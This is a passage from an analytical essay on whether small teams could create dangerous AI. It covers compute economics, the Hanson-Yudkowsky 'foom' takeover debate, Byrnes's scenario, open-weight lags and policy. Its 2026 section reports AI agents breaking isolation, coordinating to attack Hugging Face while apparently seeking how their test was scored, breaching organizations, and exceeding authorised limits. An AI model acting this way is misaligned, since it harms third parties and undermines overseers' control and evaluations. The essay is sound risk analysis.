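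Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between compute and researchers, which makes the two strong substitutes. But this estimate treats a given amount of compute as equally useful in 2014 and 2024, although the models that companies need to test had grown enormously. In a second version, they counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models each company could run. That gave an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would make researchers and large experiments almost perfect complements.

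The data are too weak to decide between the two results. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but any change over time could distort both results. The assumption matters most for the second result, because a fixed ratio means the number of large experiments never changes. Wu's later work with Denain suggests the ratio was far off, since OpenAI spent about nine times as much on compute for its other research and development as for its final runs.

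Both results could hold for different kinds of research. A team looking for a faster way to compute attention can use careful thought in place of more GPUs, because the answer doesn't depend on model size, but a team studying how abilities change in very large models has to train such models or use someone else's.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They ask companies to publish what they spend on experiments in each area of research over time, and to count researchers separately from other staff. They found no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI models as research assistants.

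## What the cases imply about where a dangerous system could originate

A small team could contribute to a dangerous AI system by finding the idea that makes it possible, building it first, or copying one that a large developer had already built. "Dangerous" here means able to cause deaths or damage on a large scale, through either misuse or behavior the developers never intended. None of the five cases produced such a system, so they are evidence only by analogy.

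The cases strongly support the claim that a small team could find the idea behind a dangerous system. Three people in Montréal developed attention on single GPUs, and eight at Google trained each of their published Transformers on one machine. In Barnett's survey, half of 36 useful methods took less compute than training GPT-2. But the people who find an idea often don't build the most capable system that uses it. OpenAI published GPT-3 almost three years after the Transformer appeared, and none of the Transformer's inventors was among its 31 authors.

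The cases give less support to the claim that a small team could build a dangerous system first. The best precedent is AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition after training on two gaming graphics cards, but no small outside team is known to have built a leading general-purpose model since 2022. Narrow tools are easier for small teams to build. An anonymous Reddit user wrote the program that started deepfakes, and a small drug company's software listed thousands of possible poisons in six hours.

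Small teams have copied large developers' models several times, usually on somebody else's hardware. Two students copied GPT-2 within six months, but EleutherAI's volunteers reached only 18 per cent of the compute used for GPT-3.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and the company called UberTool

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued about whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. MIRI published the book.

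Yudkowsky expected that an AI would at some point improve its own program, use the improved version to find further improvements, and pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours. He and Hanson called this "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could happen on a single computer because program quality mattered far more than hardware. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes his rough estimate that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. He also expected rival projects' designs to be too different for them to use one another's improvements, so a project that got ahead would keep its whole lead.

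Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools for making better tools and plans to keep its improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what could convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team had demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing by 1968 and was trying to use its tools to develop better ones. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much, because good tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

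Yudkowsky replied that the most important factor is how quickly a project's results feed back into the project. In his view, this explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson did not see why AI systems would have more of this advantage than people with good tools.

Hanson also wrote that the best competitor pulls further ahead when competitors have very unequal resources or when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and less far ahead when they can copy one another and share standards. Leading developers now publish less than they did in 2017 and have far more hardware than anyone else, so by Hanson's criteria one competitor could get further ahead today, though both changes favour a large company over a small team.

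*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson's predictions did somewhat better overall. Yudkowsky rightly dismissed Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand that Hanson found promising. But AI designs converged, as Hanson had predicted, and a better Transformer now helps with speech, images and text. The review also agrees with Hanson that hardware is important, citing AlexNet, whose success it attributes mainly to code that ran on GPUs.

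AlexNet supports Hanson only in part, because its team applied an old method with more computing power but used hardware that anyone could buy. The review's claim that algorithms without huge compute have achieved approximately nothing is too strong, since the Montréal groups developed GANs and attention on modest hardware. The predictions the review scores are only indirect evidence about foom, because they concern the years before an AI could improve itself without human help.

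### Byrnes's argument for a cheap new method

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) defends a version of Yudkowsky's scenario in which the AI doesn't need to improve itself. He assumes that language models will never be able to do things like found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He expects that a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, eventually will.

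Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, which is fairly small, yet brains with the same basic design have learned to farm, do science and build rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns. Byrnes concludes that there is at least one powerful learning method nobody has discovered yet, and that it is probably fairly simple.

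He then guesses that such a method could train a human-level system from scratch on one consumer gaming card, with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. Taking BLOOM as the comparison, that is about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a day and a half on eight H100s. He also guesses that getting from a system that shows obvious promise to one far beyond human abilities would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. The work might take two years, or almost no time if a single training run passed both points. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system.

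Byrnes compares this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that takes little more. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text, so he expects them to have trouble going beyond what people already know.

If such a method existed, somebody might already have found it. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely go unnoticed for years, but he mentions wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also considers an objection in the style of Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects gradual progress. Developers could make up for an early version's flaws by running it faster or making many copies, so a half-finished method would already be useful, and large companies would notice it and invest. Byrnes replies that progress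 can be gradual only if some obstacle takes years to remove, and he can't see what that obstacle would be.

The cases support the start of this argument better than the rest. Small groups found important methods on cheap hardware, but none was close to a thousand times better than its rivals when it appeared. AlexNet's improvement equaled only a few years of earlier progress. The Transformer's advantage over recurrent networks may have grown to several hundredfold, but only at a scale far beyond what its inventors' machine could handle.

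Byrnes could answer that all five cases improved one family of methods, whereas he expects a new family. That is fair, and it makes the cases weak evidence against him. But his compute estimate then depends on his reading of neuroscience, which he defends elsewhere but not in this essay.

### Why the largest developers tend to get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, ask what happens when training gets cheaper for everyone. In their model, the performance p that a developer achieves depends on its investment i:

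p = f_a(f_h(i)).

The function f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves as researchers find better methods. Each improvement lets more groups afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and gives every group, including the richest, more performance for its money (the performance effect).

Suppose that training a system with some dangerous ability costs $3.9 billion today and that the cost falls 3.9-fold a year. A company with $1 billion to spend could train one after one year, a firm with $30 million after about three and a half years, and a group with $1 million after about six. By then the company could spend a thousand times the cost of training such a system, so it would probably have moved on to stronger ones.

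Pilz and colleagues think the gap is wider than this simple version suggests, because the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their best methods secret. They also describe exceptions. When a task is nearly solved, as with reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, extra spending improves results very little, so smaller groups catch up. A narrow scientific tool can also be dangerous despite needing little compute. The first version of AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a few thousand times less than GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. Large developers may also miss a dangerous ability in their own model that users discover after release.

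The model assumes that the largest developers have methods at least as good as everyone else's. Byrnes's scenario breaks that assumption, because a small group would have a much better f_a than anyone else. To overtake a company that spends a thousand times as much, the group would need a method about a thousand times more efficient, and to keep it secret until it had built the system. This did not happen in any of the five cases. The teams published their methods, and large companies quickly used them.

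### How long a smaller budget takes to catch up

The delay before a smaller group catches up follows from the same reasoning. Let R be how many times larger the leader's budget is, g the factor by which the compute for a fixed ability falls each year, and h the yearly growth in the compute a dollar buys. The smaller group can afford the ability after

t = ln R / ln(g × h) years.

Suppose the leader spends $350 million on a training run and the smaller group has $350,000, about what GPT-NeoX-20B's final run would have cost. R is then 1,000. With g at 3 and h at 1.3, the price falls 3.9-fold a year and

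t = 6.91 / 1.36 ≈ 5.1 years.

If g is 6, the delay is 3.4 years. The table compares these assumptions with two measured price falls and a slower scenario:

| Basis | Yearly fall in price | Delay with a thousandth of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Methods improve 3-fold, chips 1.3-fold | 3.9-fold | 5.1 years |
| Methods improve 6-fold, chips 1.3-fold | 7.8-fold | 3.4 years |
| ImageNet classifier, about $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 | 3.8-fold | 5.2 years |
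| GPT-3's performance, $4.6 million in 2020 and a tenth of that in 2022 | 3.2-fold | 6 years |
| Methods improve 1.5-fold, chips 1.3-fold | 1.95-fold | 10.3 years |

Both measured examples come from Pilz and colleagues and support a delay of five or six years. The GPT-3 example is less reliable because the lower price was a claim by MosaicML, which sold training services. The last row uses the efficiency gain that Cunningham and colleagues cite for small training runs, and would apply if better methods helped a small group much less than a large one.

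Individual copies can take much more or less time than the formula gives. Reusing parts that others have paid for can shorten the wait, as it did for MosaicML's copy of Stable Diffusion, and donated hardware can remove it. The wait can also be longer, because a group needs people who can manage a large training run, and the secrecy around today's best models should make them slower to copy.

If the leader meanwhile increases its training compute fivefold a year, its newest model after five years uses more than 3,000 times as much compute as the model the smaller group is about to match. Whether this lead protects anyone depends on the threat. A company can use a stronger model to find and repair software flaws before people with weaker models exploit them. But Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat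 weaker one.

### How open weights shorten the wait

A small group that can download a model doesn't have to wait until it can afford to train one. In a May 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months. Both estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap on that index was 8 points in the newer analysis.

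Open models probably trail by more than four months on some comparisons. Epoch AI likens the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In the same data, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, just above GPT-5's 150.0 from August 2025. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, open models trailed by about seven months.

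The lag has also varied over time. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 came only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, though it did not fully catch up. By August 2026, the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic's models so profitable, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Even a one-year lag would be far shorter than the five years in the calculation.

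Small teams did not train these models. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take a server with eight H100s almost 60 years. A small group therefore depends on large companies to keep releasing weights, just as Kilcher depended on EleutherAI for GPT-4chan. Running such a model takes far less hardware. Kimi K2's trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, take up 500 gigabytes and fit in that server's memory.

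### The evidence from 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI is one of the largest developers, as Pilz and colleagues would have expected of the developer of such a model, and no small team is known to have built anything comparable.

OpenAI's agents had already caused a serious incident that July, when they broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. This happened without anyone stealing or copying the model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR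 thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

Other incidents involved large developers. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the tests had been set up incorrectly. In late September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

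These events are good evidence about today's language models but little evidence about Byrnes's scenario. He expects his new method to look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds, so he too would predict that small teams had produced nothing alarming yet. Large developers also run more tests and face more scrutiny, which makes their incidents more likely to become public. But Byrnes considers the risks before a new method arrives to be a lesser problem, and that view is harder to maintain after an attack by hundreds of agents.

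If the average lag of four months also applied to hacking, a downloadable model with Astra's abilities would appear around January 2027. This estimate is rough, because the index measures general ability and a developer might decide not to release such a model.

### What each view asks of policy

Pilz and colleagues want governments to supervise the developers that use the most compute. Governments could require these developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and share the results, which would give everyone else time to prepare. A compute threshold is one way to decide which developers to supervise. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

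As methods improve, a fixed compute threshold covers fewer of the systems with a given ability. If the compute needed for that ability falls threefold a year, a system that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take about 4 × 10²² in five years, less than EleutherAI's volunteers used for GPT-NeoX-20B. If it falls sixfold a year, the system will take 1.3 × 10²¹, close to the compute used for the largest latent diffusion model in the 2021 paper. Epoch AI's data suggest that compute requirements are already falling. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly 86 times less compute, though the figure for Grok 4 is speculative and Moonshot, Kimi's developer, may have learned from other companies' models.

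If regulators lowered the threshold every year, they would eventually have to supervise universities and small start-ups. Pilz and colleagues accept that oversight of large developers works only for a time. They want governments to use that time to build defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Byrnes thinks tracking large data centres would help only a little, because the system he fears would not need one.

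Limits on releasing weights are meant to prevent copying. Pilz and colleagues recommend giving trusted researchers controlled access to advanced models instead of publishing the weights, since nobody can take back a published model. For a group with a small budget, this could lengthen the wait for such a model from months to years. It would not stop thieves or well-funded rivals, and it would require international agreement, because Chinese companies made most of the strongest open models in Epoch AI's data. University researchers, such as the group behind DPO, would also lose models they could use to test their methods.

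Hanson's argument favours more openness. He advised that anyone worried about one competitor dominating should promote the conditions that keep competitors close together, including information leaks and shared standards. Openness makes it less likely that one group controls a uniquely powerful system, but more likely that many groups have a dangerous one. People who fear a takeover by a single AI or company will therefore weigh openness differently from people who fear a homemade biological weapon.

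MIRI, where Barnett also works, wants to limit research as well as compute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), its researchers propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and prohibit research that moves the field closer to AI systems far beyond human ability. Barnett's survey supports the case for restricting research too.

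Such a ban would be hard to enforce. A large data centre is difficult to hide, but an experiment on eight GPUs looks much like any other use of a server. Governments could still reach many of the people involved, since most of the small teams in Barnett's survey worked in industry. They would also have to decide which research to prohibit, and a method like FlashAttention makes both harmless and dangerous models cheaper. A ban might also push some researchers to work in secret, where a small team could keep a lead that it would have lost by publishing.

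Byrnes would like advanced AI to arrive later, but he thinks rules against small experiments are so unlikely that discussing them is a waste of time. He also worries that campaigns against language models help researchers trying to replace those models, who can present their own work as the safer alternative. He would rather people work out how to control brain-like AI now, before anyone knows how to build it.
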